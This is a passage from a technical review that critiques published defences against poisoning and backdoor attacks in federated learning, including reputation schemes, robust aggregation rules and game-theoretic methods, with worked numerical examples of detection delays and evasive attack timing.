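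The server carries nothing from one round to the next except the global model. Karakulev and colleagues state that they treat each round as an independent task, so the method is not a filter in the sense used here. The method responds at once when a client changes its behaviour, and an attacker gains nothing by building up a good record. But if an attack makes the updates only slightly unusual, the server does not combine the weak evidence from successive rounds.

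A server could add the missing memory between rounds by giving the filter the final $\varepsilon$ as a detection score. In the hospital example, $\varepsilon$ ends near 0.2 with the attack and would still end near 0.1 if client 10 were honest, because client 9 counts as compromised either way. The operator would have to measure how $\varepsilon$ varies in rounds with and without an attack, which Karakulev and colleagues do not report.

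### Poisoning and data drift

A legitimate change in the data can set off the same alarms as an attack. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT* (Alhelou, Singh and Wang, University of Essex) addresses both problems with a control loop. Five clients train a model that detects intrusions in industrial networks. From the second round on, the server computes the length of every client's update. If any length is more than one standard deviation above the mean, the server uses Krum, which selects the single update closest to its neighbours. Otherwise it uses the plain average.

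This threshold is so low that the alarm has almost no value. If the lengths of five honest clients' updates are normally distributed, at least one exceeds the threshold in about 90% of rounds. Even an alarm that never missed an attack would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. The rule also tests only length, which sign-flipping leaves unchanged.

During development, Alhelou and colleagues used separate tests for drift, which compare the distribution of each data feature at a client with a reference sample. If the distributions differ, the server gives the client less weight and the client retrains for two more passes over its recent data. The intrusion detector's F1 score was 0.837 without drift. A sudden drift in 40% of clients lowered it to 0.689, and these measures raised it to 0.819.

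The comparison requires access to the clients' data, which the server does not have. Clients could run it themselves, but a malicious client could then claim that its strange updates were due to drift. With about 323,000 samples per client and an equally large reference sample, the statistical test would also count a difference of only half a percentage point between the cumulative distributions as drift. Most honest clients with non-IID data would differ by more than that.

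For the deployed system, Alhelou and colleagues dropped the drift tests to save computation. The final loop therefore switches to Krum for any unusual length, without checking whether poisoning or drift caused it. They consider this sufficient because Krum filters out both kinds of outlier. This protects the model for the moment, but a server that discards every drifted update will not learn from the new conditions.

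A filter with a separate drift state could use both signals. As an invented example, suppose the predicted probabilities are 0.80 for quiet, 0.10 for drift and 0.10 for attack. The length alarm goes off in 70% of rounds with drift or an attack and in 10% of quiet rounds. After an alarm, drift and attack each have a probability of 0.32. Suppose the filter also uses a drift test that is positive in 80% of rounds with drift and in 10% of all others. A positive result lowers the probability of an attack to 0.10, and a negative one raises it to 0.42.

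Alhelou and colleagues measure success by the F1 score of the intrusion detector. With 40% of clients multiplying their updates by 50, the score was 0.43 with the plain average, 0.82 with the median and 0.83 with Krum. On five Raspberry Pi computers, two of them malicious, the adaptive loop averaged 0.83 over four rounds. These results show that Krum works against these attacks, but not that the switching helps, because a server that always used Krum would have done about as well.

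The claimed advantage of switching is speed. Krum took 8 seconds per round, the plain average 1 second and the alarm 2 to 3 seconds. Alhelou and colleagues give an average of 4 to 5 seconds for the adaptive loop, assuming the plain average is used in 60% of rounds. In their log, the server used Krum in three of four rounds, which gives about 8 seconds per round, no faster than using Krum every time. With these times, switching is faster only if the alarm goes off in fewer than about two thirds of rounds.

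### FedStrategist

The server can also learn when to switch rules. *FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) describes each round by three numbers: the variance of the updates' lengths, the average cosine similarity between pairs of updates, and the length of the average update. A contextual bandit then uses these numbers to select the plain average, the median or Krum. A contextual bandit is a learning algorithm that chooses an action based on current conditions and receives an immediate reward. Here the reward is the change in accuracy on a small dataset held by the server, minus $\lambda$ times a penalty for the chosen rule. The penalty is 0.1 for the average, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum.

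The bandit records which rules earned high rewards under which conditions, but it keeps no estimate of whether an attack is under way. It treats two rounds with the same three numbers the same way, even if one follows a long quiet period and the other follows five suspicious rounds.

Haque and colleagues measured success by the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its stability over the last ten rounds. Five of the 20 clients were malicious. These clients made their updates five times larger in the loud attack and matched the average length of honest updates in the stealthy one.

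| Attack and differences between clients' data | Average | Median | Krum | FedStrategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, large differences | 20.2% | 27.4% | 10.0% | 28.7% |
| Stealthy, moderate differences | 39.4% | 33.3% | 21.4% | 38.8% |
| Loud, small differences | 43.3% | 44.4% | 40.0% | 44.3% |

FedStrategist was never more than one percentage point below the best fixed rule, and in one case it was 1.3 points above. That would be useful to an operator who does not know which rule to choose. However, the table does not show variation between repeated runs. It also contradicts the text, in which Haque and colleagues call Krum the clear winner when the data differ little, because Krum had the lowest accuracy in that case.

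They also describe $\lambda$ as a way to set the operator's tolerance of risk, with high values producing a more cautious policy. But in their results, the bandit chose the plain average in 92% of rounds at $\lambda=0.1$ and in 94% at all three higher values. We would expect this from the reward, since raising $\lambda$ makes the robust rules less attractive. Accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points per round, or 0.004 as a fraction. At $\lambda=0.5$, the reward subtracts 0.15 more for the median than for the average, which outweighs any plausible gain in accuracy if accuracy enters the formula as a fraction.

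Accuracy is a limited measure of success against the stealthy attack. Haque and colleagues argue that the plain average produced a compromised model despite its high accuracy, and that the bandit learned to prioritize the model's integrity. But the bandit used the plain average in 94% of the rounds under this attack, and the experiment includes no measure of integrity, such as the success rate of a backdoor.

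### Defence in every round

A server that always uses a robust rule doesn't need to know whether an attack is under way. The best argument for always using one is that a single plain average can ruin the model if one client replaces its update with very large random noise. A filter that responds only after two alarms would be too late to prevent this.

Al-Masri (2026), in *FedTether*, proposes a rule that can stay on permanently at little cost. The server takes the coordinate-wise median of the updates and computes each client's squared distance $e_i$ from it. It then subtracts the median of these squared distances and divides by a measure of their spread, which gives a score $z_i$. The client's usual weight is multiplied by

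$$\gamma_i=\exp\bigl(-2\max(0,\,z_i-3)\bigr).$$

Clients that score up to 3 keep their full weight. If every client is in this range, which Al-Masri calls the dead-zone, the result is the plain average. The spread always counts as at least half the median squared distance. At that minimum, a client 1.5 times as far from the median as a typical client scores 2.5 and keeps its full weight, while one twice as far scores 6 and keeps 0.2% of its weight.

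Al-Masri tested the rule with ten clients whose data differed strongly. Three of the clients were malicious. The stealthy attack adds a small change that stays within the normal variation of honest updates. The next table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over five runs.

| Rule | Stealthy attack | Sign-flipping | Large random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68.1% | 55.1% | 9.4% |
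| Median | 49.2% | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.0% | 47.2% | 9.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 38.7% | 55.2% | 72.6% |
| Geometric median | 60.9% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| FedTether | 68.5% | 60.0% | 72.4% |

Random noise reduced the plain average to the level of guessing, which is a strong argument for some permanent protection. The usual objection is that robust rules discard useful information from honest clients, and the stealthy attack supports it. Against this attack, the median was 19 percentage points worse than no defence, and Multi-Krum was 29 points worse. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the median lost 12 points and Multi-Krum lost 15.

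These losses occurred under a mild attack, so they only approximate the accuracy lost in rounds without one. A more direct measure is the gap of about 21 points between Multi-Krum and Adaptive Federated Averaging on CIFAR-10 with ten honest clients. The loss can also be close to zero. Karakulev and colleagues found that their rule matched the plain average when there were no attackers. In their backdoor experiments, where attackers try to preserve ordinary accuracy, every robust rule came within about one point of the plain average on CIFAR-10. Their clients' data were more alike than those of Al-Masri's clients, and training lasted much longer.

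FedTether kept its advantage in a larger test, in which the server drew 20 of 50 clients each round. Fifteen of the 50 were malicious, so a draw contained six malicious clients on average, but the number varied. Under the stealthy attack, FedTether reached 60% and the plain average 61%, while Multi-Krum fell to 23%. Al-Masri's tables include only runs with attackers, but he also reports that FedTether stayed close to the plain average as he varied the number of attackers from none to four.

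The dead-zone does not protect every honest client. If client 9's updates are always twice as far from the median as those of a typical hospital, it could lose almost all its influence in every round, even when there is no attack. Attackers can also stay just inside the dead-zone. Al-Masri argues that a single attacker could then do no more harm than an unusual honest client, but leaves coordinated or adaptive attackers, and attacks whose strength changes over time, to future work.

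If a permanent rule has no drawback in rounds without an attack, the threshold for using it falls to zero, and the server should use it whatever the posterior probability of attack. The posterior is still useful for deciding on measures that are burdensome under any aggregation rule, such as thorough audits, a pause in training or a return to an earlier model. An operator could therefore combine a permanent rule that has little drawback with a filter used to decide when to take these steps.

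### A test of the full filter

No published study appears to have tested a recursive filter for the threat state of a whole federated system. The closest method, the audit system of Su and colleagues, computes the probability of an attacker directly but assumes that clients never change. *TRAIL* (2024) models change, but its hidden state is the quality of a single client. It estimates this state from training accuracy and lost data packets, and the server uses it to schedule clients. The Kalman filter of Zhang and colleagues also tracks clients individually.

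*Joint attack detection and secure state estimation of cyber-physical systems* (2016) contains the complete recursion for a physical system under computer control. The recursion's two parameters correspond to $a$ and $1-d$, and the paper treats both as settings for the operator to tune. Its results do not show how well the filter works on federated updates from clients with non-IID data.

A convincing test in federated training would report at least the following:

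- **Errors of the alarm.** The test needs separate detection and false-alarm rates for whole rounds, at several stages of training, and runs with no attacker at all.
- **Calibration.** The posteriors should match the observed frequencies of attack, including for attacks that the experimenters did not use to set the likelihoods.
- **Timing.** The results should include the distribution of detection delays, the share of attacks detected before they end, and the time the posterior takes to fall afterwards.
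- **Honest disturbances.** Some runs should contain data drift, software faults and unusual clients but no attack.
- **Effect on the model.** Accuracy and backdoor success show whether better estimates lead to better protection.

Experimenters should compare the filter with the same alarm without memory, a static accumulator and a permanent robust rule. Without the memoryless version, they could not tell whether an improvement came from the filter or the alarm. They should also run the filter with wrong values of $a$ and $d$, since no operator will know the right ones.

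Such a test would need many training runs. With $a=0.02$ and $d=0.10$, a new attack begins about once every 60 rounds, so 100 attacks require about 6,000 rounds, or 60 runs of 100 rounds each. If the filter detected 90 of them in time, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would still run from about 83% to 94%. Experimenters could save work by recording the alarms once and replaying them through several filters, but this gives correct results only if the filter does not influence training. Once the server acts on the posterior, the model and later updates change, so each version of the filter needs its own runs.

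## Simulations and game models with attackers that change or react

Experiments with scripted changes test whether a server updates its belief quickly enough when a client switches role during training. In game models, the attacker can adjust to the server's defence.

### Clients that switch role

In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility* (2021), clients switch roles at epoch 100. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (2021), which introduces the attestedFL defence, includes attackers that start late and clients that change roles at random. A server that relies on long records, such as Adaptive Federated Averaging's plain count of past verdicts, has difficulty with such changes. The server should also detect when a client's updates improve, so that an honest hospital regains its influence after repairing a software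 fault.

*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers that send honest updates in 70% of rounds and harmful ones in 30%. In one set of tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious, and the server drew ten clients in each of 200 rounds. If the malicious clients choose their attack rounds independently, about half of all rounds contain no harmful update. Each client takes part in 20 rounds on average, so a typical attacker sends only about six harmful updates.

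The server gives every client a reputation between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. It combines three scores: how closely an update follows the direction of the client's earlier ones, how far it lies from the other updates in the round, and how regularly the client takes part and responds. The server excludes a client whose reputation $R$ is below half of a threshold $\Theta$. After each round, it adjusts the reputation by

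$$R' = \begin{cases}\min(R+0.05,\,1) & \text{after benign behaviour}\\ \max(R-0.15,\,0) & \text{after suspicious behaviour.}\end{cases}$$

The upper limit stops a long good record from building up without bound, so this rule resembles CUSUM more than a static accumulator. With $\Theta=0.5$, six suspicious rounds in a row exclude a client with full reputation, whether it had behaved well for 10 rounds or 200, and two exclude a new client. A client whose reputation has fallen to 0.10 needs three good rounds to take part again and eight to regain full trust.

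The rule is less effective against clients that alternate between attacking and behaving honestly. A client's reputation falls on average only if it looks suspicious in more than 25% of its rounds. If the server recognises every harmful update and raises no false alarms, a client that attacks in 30% of its rounds loses 0.01 per round on average. At that rate, its reputation would take 25 rounds to fall from 0.5 to 0.25. If the server recognises only 80% of the harmful updates, the reputation rises instead. Client 9, the honest hospital that a detector flags in 60% of rounds, would lose 0.07 per round and be excluded after about four rounds.

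The printed algorithm also makes recovery harder than the formula suggests. It recalculates a client's reputation from the three scores whenever the client takes part, so the steps of 0.05 and 0.15 have a lasting effect only on absent clients. The server selects only clients above the exclusion limit, and an absent client below it loses another 0.15 every round. An honest client with a brief fault could be permanently excluded, although an illustration by Younesi and colleagues shows noisy honest clients recovering.

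The threshold itself changes during training:

$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4\times\text{convergence} - 0.5\times\text{share of suspicious clients}.$$

If a fifth of the clients look suspicious, the threshold for accepting a client drops by 0.1. This is meant to keep the server from excluding too many clients during an attack, but it also helps an attacker who controls many of them. A server that first estimates whether an attack is under way becomes stricter instead, because each sign of an attack raises its estimate of the probability that any given client is malicious.

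One of the three scores cannot work as printed. The server divides each parameter's deviation by that parameter's standard deviation in the round, then takes the square root of the sum of squares. A typical client's distance is then the square root of the number of parameters, or about 656 for the smallest model tested. The score starts to fall at a distance of 2.5 and halves with every additional 1.4, so every client would score almost zero. The code that produced the results must scale the distance differently.

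The F1 scores that Younesi and colleagues report as detection quality probably measure how well the trained model classifies images, so an operator cannot calculate likelihood ratios from them. The scores under the alternating attack are 0.916 on MNIST and 0.787 on CIFAR-10, but the same table also lists a score of 0.958 on MNIST with no attack, when there are no attackers to detect. For two attacks that imitate the statistics of honest updates, five of the six F1 scores are identical to the model's accuracy in another table. The paper also doesn't report detection delays or the number of missed attack rounds.

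The best evidence on memory comes from tests in which the researchers switched off parts of the defence. Without the reputation steps, accuracy fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points under the alternating attack, compared with 3.7 under label-flipping, 4.9 under random noise and 5.7 when attackers enlarged their updates. This is consistent with memory mattering most against attackers that pause, but the differences are small, and the table does not show how much the five repeated runs varied.

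### Reputation as a moving average

A moving average is a simpler way to give old behaviour less weight. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (Rahmati and Rahmati, 2026) uses one with a factor of 0.9 while training a model to recognise attacks on industrial networks. Identifying malicious clients took 15 to 20 rounds, and some attackers temporarily regained reputation. The reported accuracy of 96.8% measures how well the finished model classifies network traffic, not how well the server recognises malicious clients.

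The delay follows largely from the formula. If $q$ is the score for the client's latest update, the reputation becomes

$$R' = 0.9R + 0.1q .$$

Suppose honest updates score 1, harmful ones score 0 and the server never misjudges an update. If a client with full reputation starts to attack in every round, its reputation falls to 0.21 after 15 rounds and to 0.12 after 20. With an exclusion threshold in this range, even a server with perfect detection would need 15 to 20 rounds to exclude the attacker. A higher threshold would exclude attackers sooner, but it would also exclude more honest clients with unusual data.

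A client can easily regain reputation under the same formula. If a client at 0.12 starts sending honest updates and the server keeps scoring them, its reputation exceeds 0.5 after six rounds. If a client alternates between five harmful and five honest rounds, its reputation ends up moving between 0.37 and 0.63, so a server with a threshold of 0.2 would never exclude it.

None of these reputations is a posterior probability. The moving average changes by at most 0.1 per round. Even an unmistakable backdoor would lower a reputation only from 1 to 0.9, whereas Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise a 1% probability that the client is malicious to 91%. A reputation of 0.2 also does not mean that 80% of clients with that score are malicious, so an operator cannot use it in the formula that weighs false alarms against missed attacks.

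An operator can still use a client's reputation as a detection score by measuring how often honest and malicious clients reach each value. The server should then recalculate the probability that a client is malicious from its current reputation, instead of multiplying the previous odds by a new likelihood ratio each round. Because the reputation is a moving average, successive values share most of their evidence, so multiplying would count each bad update many times.

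### StratFL

Twarakavi and Nadendla model StratFL as a game between a server and an attacker who cannot see each other's choices. The attacker controls some clients and chooses a strength $a$ between 0 and 1. A compromised client whose honest gradient is $g$ trains with $(1-2a)g$ instead. At $a=0$ the client behaves honestly, at $a=0.5$ it returns the model unchanged, and at $a=1$ it reverses its update. The server chooses a weight $s_k$ for each client.

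The server wants a low loss on 1,000 labelled images of its own. The attacker wants a high loss on a separate set of 1,000 images, but also wants its clients to keep their weight. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(a,s)\bigr] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k}(1-s_k)\Bigr],$$

where $L$ is the loss of the combined model and the sum covers only compromised clients. With a high $\lambda$, the attacker values staying hidden more than doing damage.

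Each side forms a belief about the other from its own images. The server averages the sigmoid scores described earlier over the last five rounds. To judge whether the server is still using its clients' models, the attacker calculates similar scores by comparing the loss of those models with that of the new global model. Each side then adjusts its choices slightly in the direction that should improve its own result.

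The experiments used ten clients and 50 rounds. On MNIST, StratFL stayed above 99% accuracy with up to 70% of clients compromised, while the median and the trimmed mean fell to 10% once half were compromised. StratFL's accuracy dropped with 80% of clients compromised and reached 10% with 90% compromised, when only one client was honest. On CIFAR-10, every method lost accuracy as the number of attackers grew, but Twarakavi and Nadendla report that StratFL stayed ahead of the others.

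A server with labelled images can withstand a malicious majority because it can check whether each client's model improves on the last one, whereas the median works only if most clients are honest. The check is also easy here because each client holds a random share of the same dataset and no honest client resembles client 9.

The results with fewer attackers are weak evidence for any defence, because the model can still learn under plain averaging. If all clients have the same honest gradient and a share $\alpha$ of them is compromised, plain averaging multiplies the gradient by $1-2\alpha a$. With 40% compromised and a full reversal ($a=1$), this factor is 0.2, so the model still learns, but more slowly. Up to that share, all the methods stayed near 99% accuracy on MNIST. If half the clients are compromised and fully reverse their gradients, the factor is zero and learning stops.

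### What StratFL's belief measures

The server's belief is an average of scores and uses no prior or likelihood. As the earlier example showed, the score as printed also has the wrong sign, because it rises when a client's model improves.

Reversing the sign does not turn the score into a probability. Suppose the global model has a loss of 0.05, which is plausible late in training on MNIST, and an honest client lowers it to 0.04. With the sign corrected, this client scores 0.498 and a client that returns the model unchanged scores just over 0.500, so the server can hardly tell them apart. If all ten clients are honest and each scores about 0.5, the product formula gives a 99.9% chance that at least one is compromised.

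A severe attack does raise the score, to 0.90 for a client whose model is reduced to guessing among ten digits (a loss of about 2.3). But if the client attacks in only one of every five rounds, its average score is 0.58. The window also drops each attack after five rounds, so a client that waits that long looks the same as one that has never attacked. The static accumulator has the opposite fault, since it may never detect an attacker who is active in fewer than about 43% of rounds.

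Twarakavi and Nadendla report that the beliefs converge within ten rounds, but their measure uses the selection weights instead of the beliefs:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(1-s_k-\gamma_k)^2 .$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is 1 for a compromised client and 0 for an honest one. The published measure averages this error over rounds. The measure is zero when honest clients have a weight of 1 and compromised ones a weight of 0. The reported values are below 0.03 after ten rounds. This is evidence that the server learned useful weights, but the probabilities behind them could still be badly calibrated.

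The printed algorithm adds to the confusion because it passes the result of the belief update directly to the weights. The original score would at least have the right sign if it were used as a measure of trust, but scores near 0.5 would give an error of about 0.25, far above the published values. The code must therefore do something more, perhaps the gradient steps described in the text.

The largest remaining error, 0.010 on MNIST, occurred with a single attacker, which is also the most realistic case. Twarakavi and Nadendla attribute this error to the attacker's client. If 0.010 is the final-round error, the client still had a weight of about 0.32, compared with 1 for each honest client, and its share of the total influence had fallen from 10% to about 3%.

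The runs also provide little evidence about intermittent attacks, which StratFL is meant to counter. According to Twarakavi and Nadendla, the attacker keeps its strength constant once the weights have converged. An attacker who stops for 20 rounds and then returns would be a harder test of a five-round memory. The paper does not report how long the server takes to recognise such a return or how quickly an honest client regains its weight after a fault.

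### An attacker who knows the filter

The two-state filter can fail in a similar way if the attacker knows its settings. For the detector with normally distributed scores and a threshold of 1.28, a full-strength attack raises the mean score by 1.8 and sets off the alarm in 70% of rounds. A half-strength attack raises the mean by only 0.9 and sets off the alarm in 35% of rounds. The filter still uses the 70% rate, so it divides the odds of an attack by 3 after every round without an alarm, although such a round is now only weak evidence that there is no attack.

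Suppose that the server uses the median whenever the posterior exceeds 0.5, that the median stops all damage, and that damage is otherwise proportional to the attack's strength. The next table shows the long-run results when $a=0.02$, $d=0.10$, and the attack continues.

| Attack | Rounds with an alarm | Rounds with the median | Average damage per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 70% | 88% | 0.12 |
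| Half strength | 35% | 28% | 0.36 |

The weaker attack does three times as much damage. The filter is accurate against the attack the operator measured it on, so the attacker has a reason to choose a different one.

The attacker can also time attacks to keep the posterior low. After a long quiet period, a single alarm raises it to only 0.17, so the attacker can attack at full strength for one round and then pause for two. If every attack sets off the alarm and every pause is silent, the posterior peaks at about 0.31 however many times the attacker repeats this cycle. The server would use the median only if a false alarm occurred during a pause. *STAIN-FL* (2026) finds that sparse attacks like this can leave lasting backdoors even though most rounds are clean.

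A dormant state helps with the timing because it lets the server keep track of an attacker who is probably present but not attacking. But its transition probabilities also describe an attacker who starts and stops without regard to the server. If the attacker waits until the posterior is low, the chance of a new attack depends on the posterior. The server then needs a model of how the attacker responds to set the correct transition probabilities.

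Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch more attacks, but the median would also be on in about one in ten rounds without an attack. Keeping the threshold secret helps only until the attacker infers it, for example by watching how much the global model changes after each attack.

### A prior over attack types

Game theory handles this kind of response by having the defender choose a strategy that anticipates the attacker's best reply. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower responds to it. StratFL makes the attacker the leader, because the server sees the updates before it sets the weights. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the server the leader, which fits cases where the attacker can study a defence before attacking it.

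The server does not know which attacker it will face, so it starts with a prior $Q$ over attack types. A type $\xi$ specifies each malicious client's goal, method and settings, such as the label that a backdoor should produce. Li and colleagues suggest using the frequencies of past attacks as the prior, although in the experiments they sample the types uniformly. If $\theta$ describes the server's defence and $J_D$ is its expected reward over a whole training run, the server looks for

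$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim Q}\bigl[J_D(\theta,\phi_\xi^*,\xi)\bigr].$$

Here $\phi_\xi^*$ is the strategy that an attacker of type $\xi$ would choose against this defence. This formula only prepares the server for the average attacker. Li and colleagues therefore add a step in which the server adjusts its defence to what it observes, $\tau$, once real training has begun:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\hat\nabla_\theta J_D(\tau).$$

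The server looks for a starting defence that will do well after this adjustment. The defence is a neural network that sets three numbers: the maximum length of an update, the share of extreme values that the trimmed mean discards, and the strength of a correction to the finished model. Before training begins, the server simulates a small federated system, in which it alternately improves the attacker's strategy and its own.

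The adjustment takes the place of a posterior over attack types, which would be

$$P(\xi\mid\tau)\propto Q(\xi)\,P(\tau\mid\xi,\theta).$$

A posterior would show the operator which attack is probably under way. However, computing it requires the likelihood of all the server's observations under each type of attack, and any type with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever the server observes. The adjustment can still improve the defence against an unfamiliar attack, but it does not give the operator a probability of attack on which to base other decisions, such as whether to order an audit or return to an earlier model.

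An earlier version, *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to the POMDP described above. Its hidden state includes which of the selected clients are malicious, and the server sees only the global model, but the server still doesn't calculate a belief about these clients. The paper also explains that adjusting the defence is not enough on its own, because an attacker who keeps learning can learn to evade the adjusted defence.

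### Results against fixed and learning attackers

Li and colleagues trained two main versions, one against attacks with fixed methods and the other against attackers that used reinforcement learning. The next table shows the first version's results on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the model's average accuracy over 500 rounds, followed by the backdoor's success rate. FLTrust with neuron clipping both filters updates and corrects the finished model.

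| Attack | Plain average | FLTrust with neuron clipping | Defence trained on fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% / 10% | 71% / 11% | 71% / 10% |
| Untargeted (inner-product manipulation) | 14% / 3% | 67% / 10% | 69% / 6% |
| Ordinary backdoor | 71% / 100% | 71% / 11% | 71% / 1% |
| Distributed backdoor | 70% / 78% | 66% / 99% | 67% / 28% |
| Distributed backdoor with an untargeted attack | 11% / 18% | 60% / 84% | 69% / 21% |

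The trained defence did almost no harm when there was no attack, and its advantage was largest when two kinds of attack happened together. But its training had included all of these attack methods, so the table only shows performance against known attacks. All runs used the same random seeds, and the table gives no measure of variation.

Attackers that learn are a better test. On CIFAR-10, the defence trained on fixed attacks failed to adapt to a learning attacker, while the one trained against learning attackers adapted quickly. On MNIST, the defence trained on fixed attacks adapted, but slowly. Both versions adjusted themselves during training, so the difference comes from the attackers they had been trained against. As with the half-strength attack, results against attackers who ignore the defence are a poor guide to how it will perform against attackers who respond to it.

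A learning attacker also planted backdoors in models trained on MNIST. The backdoors worked on 99% of triggered inputs when the server used Krum, and on 90% when it used CRFL, which limits the length of updates and adds noise. They worked on 21% when the server used the defence trained on learning attackers. That defence did no better than CRFL against the distributed backdoor, which worked on 23% of triggered inputs with the trained defence and 22% with CRFL.

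Neither simulation nor later adjustment was enough alone. Under the inner-product attack, a defence trained only in simulation gave an accuracy of 61% on MNIST and 13% on CIFAR-10, which is close to guessing, even though the defence had worked in the simulation. A defence that started at random and was then adjusted gave 41% and 38%. Plain averaging with no attack reached 90% and 71%. An operator who measures a detector's alarm rates in simulation should therefore check them again in the real system.

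The defence also generalised to two attacks that were absent from its training. Accuracy was about 87% against both, slightly higher than against the learning attacker it was trained against. One of the two was a restricted version of that attacker, so it should have been easier to resist. Li and colleagues also prove a general bound on the loss from facing an unfamiliar attack. The bound depends on how much the resulting training runs differ from familiar ones.

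This bound is useful only for attacks that are very similar to known ones. It multiplies the difference between two kinds of training run, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the highest possible total reward. Small differences in each round add up quickly, so over 200 rounds, attacks that set off an alarm in 70% and in 60% of rounds differ by about 0.86 on this scale. The bound then allows a loss of at least 86% of the maximum reward, which is almost no guarantee. The proof that the training method converges also assumes that any gain for the attacker is a loss for the server, which fits attacks on accuracy but not a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

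### What the adjustment requires

The adjustment takes 50 of 500 rounds on MNIST and 100 of 1,000 on CIFAR-10, a tenth of training in both cases. This may be acceptable against an attack that continues until training ends. A ten-round attack would end before the server had finished adjusting, but the running filter would probably react after two or three alarms.

The server also has to estimate whether its defence is working, but it cannot measure a backdoor's success without knowing the trigger. The trust-aware Q-network has the same problem. When Li and colleagues withheld the trigger and had the server train with invented ones, the backdoor still worked on nearly half of the triggered inputs at the end of training. Results were unstable when they withheld the target label instead, because the server sometimes defended against the wrong label.

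The server reconstructed blurred versions of clients' images from their updates and searched the model for likely triggers, which reduced the backdoor's effect by nearly 70%. But reconstructing private images, even blurred ones, conflicts with the purpose of federated training, and secure aggregation would hide the individual updates that the method needs.

The simulation also depends on the server's own data. Accuracy on MNIST under the inner-product attack was 90% when the server had 100 images, but 69% when it had 20 images that included only eight of the ten digits. If the server's examples are too few or unrepresentative, the system it prepares for differs from the real one.

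An operator could use the same idea and keep an explicit posterior. The operator would first simulate an attacker who tries to do as much damage as possible against the current filter, and measure how often this attacker sets off the alarm. The operator would then add the result to the filter as another attack type and let the attacker respond to the new filter. The process can stop when further rounds of simulation no longer increase the damage much. During real training, the server would update the probability of each type by Bayes' rule.

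A weak attack would be hard to detect even with correct likelihoods. For the half-strength attack, the likelihood ratios are 3.5 for an alarm and 0.72 for a silence. The average evidence per attack round falls from 1.03 to 0.23 nats. With a mean of 1,000 rounds to a false alarm, the detection delay rises from about 7 rounds to about 30. To shorten the delay, the operator would need a better detector or additional evidence, such as audits.
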